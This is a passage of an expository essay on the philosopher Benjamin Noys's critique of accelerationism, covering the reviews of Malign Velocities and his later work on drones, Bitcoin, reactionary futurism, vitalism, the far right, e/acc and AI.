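Noys had ended his 2008 post with Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as an emergency brake, and in *Malign Velocities* he gives it a chapter. Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history. In notes from 1940, Benjamin suggested that they might instead be the passengers reaching for the brake. He was criticising the German Social Democrats, who thought technical progress was carrying them towards socialism and so had little reason to do more than wait.

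Noys connects the image with Benjamin's 1932 radio talk for children about the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879, when a Scottish railway bridge collapsed in a storm and a passenger train fell into the river. The stationmaster sent a second locomotive along the bridge to find out what had happened. Its driver saw the gap by moonlight and braked so violently that he almost left the rails. Noys cannot show that Benjamin was thinking of this driver eight years later, but the story illustrates Noys's own point that braking is itself dangerous and people do it because the track ahead has gone.

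Noys's position is different from asking everyone to slow down. Berardi had recommended withdrawal and "frugal expectations", and Noys replied that many people already have frugal expectations. He was kinder to the critic Timothy Brennan, who praised the slower pace of socialist Cuba, because Brennan at least offered people some pleasure.

Noys wants to interrupt dependence on the market. He calls for decommodification, which means taking parts of life out of the market by returning privatised services to public control, protecting benefits and resisting outsourcing. He cites a campaign against outsourcing by staff and students at the University of Sussex. The fewer necessities people have to buy, the less they depend on whatever work an employer offers. Noys admits that this is unglamorous "compared to space travel", and he expects believers in "absolute communism or absolute acceleration"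 to dismiss it as merely reactive. The proposal extends his 2010 defence of the health service.

Noys replies directly to Williams and Srnicek only in the conclusion. He welcomes their break with Land but thinks it leaves them with nothing in the present to accelerate. They had dismissed high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than people can perceive, as merely fast and stupid. The better kind of acceleration would begin after a revolution, which would come from the old conflict between workers and capital. Noys doubts that a freer society would need to accelerate, and quotes Adorno's thought that it might leave some possibilities unused. He also finds their futurism nostalgic because it looks back to the space programmes of the last century.

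Noys also calls contemporary accelerationism a "postgraduate disorder", a fantasy for educated people about to enter a bad job market. This criticism is less fair, because it may explain accelerationism's appeal but is not an argument against economic planning.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams called for full automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income. A basic income would make people less dependent on a job to live, which is also what Noys wants from decommodification. The two sides disagree more about where to begin, since Noys starts with services and protections that people can defend now, while Srnicek and Williams start with a large plan and the technology to carry it out.

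### The reviews

Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, called Noys's book excellent, but his reading of the manifesto makes part of the book seem irrelevant. He argues that the most important word for Williams and Srnicek is "repurposing", and that they have confused steering with speeding up. Brecht had called repurposing "refunctioning", and Noys discusses it at length in his chapter on the brake. If Cunningham is right, left accelerationism is largely an old Marxist idea with a new name. That would make it less original than its supporters claim, but it would also make Noys's history of people who worshipped speed a weaker argument against it. Supporters had their own history in *#Accelerate*, an anthology of more than 500 pages edited by Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian and published in the same year as Noys's book. Cunningham notes that it included nothing by Noys.

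Noys's treatment of Land drew a different complaint. In *Turing-cops and cyborg cat-women*, a review for *3:AM Magazine*, Cederström finds it hard to disagree with Noys about accelerationist fantasies but thinks Noys misses Land's style. Noys quotes Land's best-known call for more marketisation but leaves out the comic visions that follow it, including the cat-women of the review's title. Cederström reads Land as a satirist who obeys capitalism's commands so extravagantly that they become absurd. He adds that the CCRU wrote against academic life, and that Warwick pushed Land out in the late 1990s. In a 2016 review in *Angelaki*, Jason Barker also objected that Noys passes over the CCRU's institutional setting.

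Noys had conceded in his preface that he could not deny accelerationism's appeal, "particularly as an aesthetic". By 2018 he was arguing that it is best understood as an aesthetic phenomenon, one that turns politics into art. This is a fairly good answer to Cederström, whether or not he meant it as one, because Noys accepts that the style is essential and treats it as part of the problem. It is also hard to read Land's position as satire when he seems to hold something like it in earnest, a difficulty Cederström half admits when he regrets Land's later interest in the neo-reactionary right.

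Willems defends exaggerated obedience with a story about a bookshop colleague, the only employee who always followed the staff handbook's instruction to wait 45 seconds between closing one section of the door and the next. This drove everyone crazy, but it also slowed the shop down, and Willems concedes that the tactic is closer to a work stoppage than to acceleration. He also counts Noys among "the main figures of accelerationism" and thinks his objections make it stronger, which is an odd reading because Noys says in the preface that he disagrees with it. Willems's better objection is that Noys neglects Zelazny's *Lord of Light*, in which accelerationism means raising everyone up, while for Noys it seems to mean pulling everyone down. Williams and Srnicek's accelerationism is closer to Zelazny's.

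Turner mostly took Noys's side and described the book as a "stinging rereading" of the accelerationist tradition. He also asked who would sit in the control room if engineers built a new Cybersyn, and how everyone else would answer back. He went too far in suggesting that the CCRU's founders helped to legitimate Margaret Thatcher, who had left office five years before the group was formed. The phrase "Deleuzian Thatcherism" describes a likeness between ideas and does not depend on that claim. The philosopher Nina Power also drew on Noys's book in *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* (2015), where she put labour first among four subjects that accelerationists had neglected.

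The book found an audience beyond its reviewers. The University of Chichester reports that it was on the 2015 longlist for the Bread and Roses prize, was translated into Spanish in 2018, and had sold more than 4,000 copies by 10 February 2020. Ales Kot cited it in his graphic novel *Material*. In July 2017, Noys discussed techno at a Swedish music festival held at a former factory site.

The university compiled these facts to show assessors that its research had an impact, so it had good reason to present them favorably. Its claim that people would have celebrated accelerationism "uncritically" without Noys cannot be tested. It also quotes Cunningham's praise but omits the word "only". Cunningham had written that Noys "only" engages the manifesto directly in his conclusion, which is a limitation of the book.

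By October 2016 Noys was losing interest in the quarrel. That month he debated leading accelerationists at the Kaaitheater in Brussels, and in his statement for the theatre he said that the polemic had "exhausted its novelty". He wanted to talk about reactionary and possibly fascist visions of the future, whose supporters also had uses for technology. In 2014 he had given only a sentence to Land's interest in Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and neo-reactionary writer, saying that it made criticism of Land's latest work superfluous, but by 2016 he thought that reactionary ideas about the future needed an answer.

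## Later books, the far right and artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

Noys was looking for accelerationist fantasies outside philosophy well before he tired of the argument with Williams and Srnicek. He found one in the military drone. Both admirers and critics tended to describe drones as all-seeing, deadly gods, and one operator reportedly felt like a god hurling thunderbolts. In *Drone Metaphysics*, Noys (2015) worried that such descriptions flattered a "mundane and brutal surveillance and killing device".

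Noys doubts that pointing out the drone's physical limits will end its appeal. He accepts that a Predator flies at 84 miles an hour, is vulnerable to anti-aircraft fire and needs more staff than a conventional plane. But he argues that people who dream of escaping the body already know that they keep failing, and each failure gives them something new to overcome. His best example is Rex Warner's novel *The Aerodrome* (1941), in which a fascist air force with pilotless planes sets out to remake a muddled English village. The village wins, but Noys finds the ending unconvincing because the air force needs muddle to purify.

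He also draws on Theodor Adorno's remarks about the V-1 and V-2, the German "robot-bombs" of 1944. Adorno noticed that people seemed to need all their energy to turn themselves into parts of a mechanical process. Noys sees the same effort in drone crews. In February 2010, operators watching a group of Afghans in Oruzgan province reclassified women and children as armed men of military age, then directed helicopters that killed at least 23 civilians.

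Noys concluded that critics should look for points where people can interrupt or refuse this joint work of crews and machines. This applies his 2010 idea of negativity to a new subject. His evidence comes mostly from novels and philosophers, and he does not say who would refuse, although the pilots, mechanics and analysts on an air base have very different chances to do so.

### Brexit, Bitcoin and the reactionary right

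Accelerationists are impatient with national limits, while the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union appealed to memories of an older England. In *Arguments within English Theory*, Noys (2019) argues that this backward-looking Englishness shaped even the accelerationists' wish to escape it. He reads Brexit, too, as the product of a particularly English kind of modernisation. A quarrel among a small number of theorists can't explain why 17.4 million people voted to leave, so the argument works better as a comment on accelerationists than on voters.

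Bitcoin gave him a stronger case, because Nick Land was one of its supporters. In a CoinDesk interview, *Professor Ben Noys* (2020), he said that bitcoin is the most virtual kind of money, yet its owners value it as something solid that governments cannot touch. By solid, Noys means secure from interference, since bitcoin's price is volatile. It therefore appeals to people who want institutions to dissolve but want the division between those who possess value and those who don't to remain.

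Every kind of money draws that line, so Noys needed a further step in his argument, which he found in the neo-reactionaries. They treat the wealthy as better people, and those who gambled on digital currency as the new lords. He allowed that currencies outside state control could also serve egalitarian politics, and he suspected that many of the people pushing them to the right had never used one. In the article *Stable Dematerialisations*, published that May, Noys (2020) added technical skill to the things that separate insiders from everyone else.

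The book chapter *Planetary Technology and Reactionary Accelerationism* (Noys, 2023) is Noys's fullest answer to the reactionary futurists he had warned about in Brussels. It discusses three writers who accept technology only if it serves a people or a race. The philosopher Martin Heidegger seems to reject technology, but also hopes to pass through it to something beyond. Ernst Jünger, a German soldier and novelist, imagined workers fused with their machines, and after the war transferred his hopes to the tech entrepreneur and the "anarch", his name for an inwardly free individual. Land wants technology to rank human groups, and supports the ranking with pseudo-science. According to Noys, all three treat technology as if it were a force of nature.

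Heidegger fits awkwardly in the group because he never wanted to speed anything up. He belongs only if "accelerationism" covers anyone who thinks the way out of modern technology leads through it. That definition would include many people, some of them on the left.

### The missing present

In a lecture that appeared on blogs in March 2021, Noys turned from technology to time. Franco Berardi and Mark Fisher had written about "the slow cancellation of the future", the sense that culture no longer produces anything new. Noys thought theorists had responded badly, either by inventing utopias or by going back to an original wound in the distant past, and that both responses treated the present as a dead interval. He proposed to "de-invent the future", a dig at Srnicek and Williams's *Inventing the Future*, and to treat the present as a time when people are already struggling.

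Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic and edited Fisher's last lectures, replied twice. The first post, *The Slow Cancellation of… Sorry, What Were We Talking About?* (2021), responded only to the abstract of the talk. Colquhoun could not see how Noys differed from Fisher, who had complained for years that the left would not face the present. Fisher used the term "reflexive impotence" to describe people who know that things are bad but are sure they can do nothing about it, a belief that helps to make itself true. Colquhoun added that Alex Williams had also started from the present, and that Noys should have remembered this because he had argued with Williams in 2008.

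After reading the lecture, Colquhoun made some concessions in a follow-up on Xenogothic. Noys had admitted that theorists turn to the past and the future to address the present. He objected that they describe the present as stagnant or decadent, a habit he traced to Nietzsche. He said Fisher attacked capitalism as resentful and levelling, much as Nietzsche had attacked "slave morality", and so kept an aristocrat's outlook even while crediting the working class with a taste for experiment.

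Colquhoun granted that Fisher's allegiances may have been confused, but pointed out that Fisher looked to popular culture, from The Jam to Russell Brand, to help people recognise feelings they had not yet put into words. Noys has a point about Fisher's tone, but this use of popular culture is hard to call elitist, and Colquhoun is more convincing about Fisher's aims.

They also clashed over Mario Tronti, the Italian Marxist whose work influenced Negri's. Noys cited Tronti's explanation of the 1929 crash, that a lack of workers' struggles had deprived capitalists of the knowledge they normally gain by fighting them. Colquhoun read this as advice to do nothing, and replied that the left had tried that after 2008 and got austerity. The passage explains a crisis without recommending any course of action, and Noys had publicly supported campaigns against outsourcing. But Colquhoun's suspicion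 is understandable, since a theory of how passivity harms capital gives people little reason to act.

### Language, crisis and Bataille again

The university's list of Noys's publications includes three books from 2023. One of them, *The Matter of Language*, defends language as a subject for theory after it had gone out of fashion. Many younger theorists had tired of the poststructuralists' extensive writing on language and turned to matter and objects instead. Noys argues that they also lost the means to understand abstraction, and that they attributed to things the will and freedom philosophers had once attributed to people. According to Seagull Books' description, he instead treats language as a "site of struggle" and reads poetry for alienation and class conflict. The argument follows from what he wrote about real abstraction in 2010.

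*Crisis and Criticism* collects the essays Noys wrote between 2009 and 2021 about responses to the financial crash. He objects to the habit of treating an economic crisis like the weather, as something beyond anyone's control. He thinks writers and activists retreated into fantasies of apocalypse when they should have asked what in capitalism had caused the crash.

Noys also returned to Bataille. He and Alberto Toscano edited a volume of Bataille's critical essays from 1944 to 1948, the period in which Bataille founded the review *Critique*. Noys had growing doubts about Bataille's politics, but he evidently still wanted more people to read the work.

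### The good life

Vitalism began as the biological theory that living things contain a special force that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Biologists had largely given it up by the middle of the twentieth century, but philosophers kept versions of it, especially Henri Bergson and, through him, Deleuze. In *Pandemic Life*, an excerpt from his book *Envisioning the Good Life*, Noys (2025) applies the word broadly to any appeal to "a force of life that exceeds determination". Vitalists in this sense see life as naturally rebellious and believe people find the good life by letting it break through whatever contains it.

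The book examines several versions of this idea. *Envisioning the good life* (Noys, 2025) describes thinkers who picture life as savage and excessive, others who see it as damaged and in flight from power, and others who hope for a redeemed life in a new, scattered community. A single writer can hold more than one of these views. Giorgio Agamben is best known for his bleak account of *homo sacer* and "bare life", which Noys still thinks anticipated the camps and surveillance of the war on terror. But Agamben also looks forward to a life beyond the state and capitalism that would redeem this suffering. Noys takes this hope seriously rather than dismissing it as a religious illusion, but he denies that vitalists can deliver such a life.

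Noys's test case is Covid-19. Agamben opposed the lockdowns as an extension of state control, drawing on biopolitics, Michel Foucault's term for how modern governments manage the health, births and deaths of whole populations. Noys grants that the lockdowns were open to reasonable dispute and did harm. But they also protected people, and many of the public supported them, particularly for the sake of the elderly. He calls this a "mass biopolitics", in which people demand that they and their neighbours be kept alive. Because Agamben opposes life to control, he cannot account for a frightened public that asks for more control in order to live.

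This is the most convincing part of his case, and it changes the emphasis of his earlier work. In *The Culture of Death* he had grouped medical and political authorities together as powers that leave people exposed. Twenty years later he defends public health measures against Agamben, whose ideas were close to that book's. However, public support doesn't settle whether a particular lockdown was right, since a majority can back restrictions that mainly burden other people. Noys offers no rule for distinguishing protective control from the kind Agamben fears.

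More generally, Noys objects that vitalists replace reality with a myth. They want an image of life strong enough to move people to act, but the image becomes an end in itself. People who wait for life to overflow its limits may despair when it does not. Vitalists also describe life as separate from society, which repeats the fragmentation that people already suffer.

Noys's criticism of vitalism resembles his earlier criticism of affirmationism. Vitalists treat life much as he thought Negri treated the multitude, as a good force already present everywhere, and so they neglect the practical question of how to win anything. Deleuze is important to both arguments. After dealing with philosophers' habit of affirming in the 2010 book, Noys concentrates in the later one on life, which many of them affirm.

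In 2010 Noys's remedy for affirmation was negation, but he now says openly what he supports, which partly answers Peden's objection to the earlier book. He wants an "integrated" understanding of life, in which people see themselves as part of society and of nature as a whole. The pandemic illustrates this, because human encroachment on nature had opened new routes for viruses, and stopping the disease required countries to work together.

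Noys wants people to notice which parts of the good life they have now and work out how to extend them to everyone, rather than imagine a new utopia. This idea continues from his 2021 lecture about the neglected present. Health care is an obvious candidate. But Noys also suggests that people may already know what the good life is without being able to say it, which is a lot to assume. Patients who share a hospital ward may disagree about religion, family and how much a person ought to work, and it is not clear how an integrated view of life would settle their differences.

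### The corpse and the questions it left

Zero Books published a second edition of *Malign Velocities* in December 2025. Its new preface, *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, had appeared in the art journal *e-flux* on 14 November (Noys, 2025). By then few people on the left still called themselves accelerationists, and Noys begins the preface by asking why anyone should bother to kick the body. The newsletter The Paris End (2026) later cited the title as a sign that left accelerationism had died down, though it wrote that accelerationism in general had become "somewhat mainstream" because of AI. Noys would probably not object, since he also wrote that rumours of the movement's death were exaggerated.

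Noys credits the accelerationists with challenging a left that was often afraid of technology. But he thinks they replaced the fear with a love that was "largely just an inversion", because it was no more critical than the fear. He praises *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), in which Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim argue that accelerationists and ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour both prefer myth to reason. Fluss is a sympathetic colleague who discussed Noys's essays with him in Historical Materialism's *Crisis and Criticism (with Benjamin Noys and Harrison Fluss)*.

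The verdict of uncritical love fits Land better than it fits Williams and Srnicek, whose plan to take over existing networks was about who should control them. Noys may think they trusted those networks too much, but that is a different fault.

Noys is more persuasive on the style of the period. In the 2010s one group after another announced that nearly everyone before it had made the same basic mistake. Accelerationists called it "folk politics", communizers called it "programmatism", and the speculative realists, who wanted philosophy to reach a world independent of human thought, called it "correlationism". Noys compares these groups to Heidegger, who dismissed most of Western philosophy as metaphysics. The new movements had wanted to escape that sort of theory, but they dismissed their predecessors in the same way.

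Nietzsche's influence survived this clear-out. Noys had noted it in 2014 but now says that he underestimated it. Accelerationists took from Nietzsche their aggressive tone, their scorn for bourgeois culture and their liking for myth. Noys says that the English translation of Domenico Losurdo's long study of Nietzsche (2020) and the reissue of Georg Lukács's *The Destruction of Reason* (2021) gave critics better resources for answering Nietzsche. He now thinks that left accelerationists tried to combine left-wing ethics with a right-wing theory of knowledge.

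He adds that his own work was "vulnerable" to the same criticism, because it had adopted a Nietzschean view of politics that depended on will and choice. He doesn't say which books he means, but *The Persistence of the Negative* seems the likeliest, since Noys asked there for acts of interruption and said less about what would justify one act over another. If so, the admission is serious and may help explain why Noys later talks about reason and integrated life.

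The new criticism has its own weakness because it applies to almost everyone. Some people on the edges of accelerationism turned to Hegel and to reason, which ought to count in their favour. Noys replies that they remain Nietzschean because they still emphasise choice and will. He adds that Robert Pippin, an American philosopher they rely on, has recently moved towards Heidegger, but Pippin's later interests are poor evidence of what his readers believe.

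### Far-right violence and e/acc

Noys finds two places where people still use the word "accelerationism". One is the violent far right, whose members hope to accelerate social conflict by attacking places where races and religions mix. They publish manifestos, livestream their attacks and circulate memes. Noys calls this kind of accelerationist "a malign influencer". The description fits the gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and used the word in his manifesto, though the preface names no attacks.

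Noys compares this violence to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, where far-right militants used terror to create a demand for authoritarian government. The comparison is limited, because many of today's neo-Nazi accelerationists want the state to collapse. It is also doubtful that they belong to the same tradition as Land. Their central text is *Siege*, a collection of newsletters that the American neo-Nazi James Mason wrote in the 1980s, long before Noys coined his term. Noys partly allows for this when he says that ideology in these cases works more like a label or a meme.

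The other place is the technology industry. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants companies to develop AI and other technologies fast and with little regulation. Noys summarises its aim as spreading human consciousness, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", through the universe. He says its supporters borrow from Land and science fiction and want to transcend the body, which the novelist William Gibson's characters call "the meat". Gibson imagined corporations as living, intelligent beings and meant this as a nightmare, but Noys thinks e/acc has made it a promise.

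The movement's own statement mostly supports his description. In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, and a pseudonymous co-author say they have no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligence, so his phrase about whatever replaces human consciousness is fair. "Transcend" is a little strong, because they seem not to mind whether minds stay in bodies.

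Noys leaves out their main argument, that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture more and more energy and that people should help this process along. Including it would have strengthened his case, since it is a clear example of presenting technology as a force of nature, a habit he had criticised in 2023.

Noys could also have used Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). Andreessen, a leading venture capitalist, ends it with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, Land, Nietzsche and the Futurist leader Marinetti. The list is strong evidence for the line of descent that Noys draws, although it also includes Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace.

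### What Noys says about AI

His comments on AI itself are short. In the 2020 CoinDesk interview, he criticised the belief that "AI will realize itself whether we like it or not". He said people could manage technologies but had given up many of the ways to do so and left it to the market, until they could no longer imagine "taking control or regulating". He rejected both the Luddite and accelerationist answers, but proposed no particular regulation.

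In the 2025 preface, Noys writes that debates about AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show that two old issues, the replacement of humans by machines and the control of technology, are still pressing. He says that AI, along with bots and memes, increasingly fills social media, and he describes spam, which by one estimate made up 90 per cent of email in the early 2010s, as a precursor of some forms of AI. This is a reasonable description of what people now find online, but it explains little about how the models work or what they can do.

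By "control" Noys means what Marxists used to call control of the means of production, so his question is about owners. AI researchers often use the same word for the problem of keeping a system within the limits its developers set. Noys doesn't discuss that problem in the preface, and he takes no position there on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

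He also does not update his economic argument from 2014, which claimed that computers only made capitalism look dynamic. Machines that can write and program are an obvious test of that claim, but the preface deals mainly with the philosophers.
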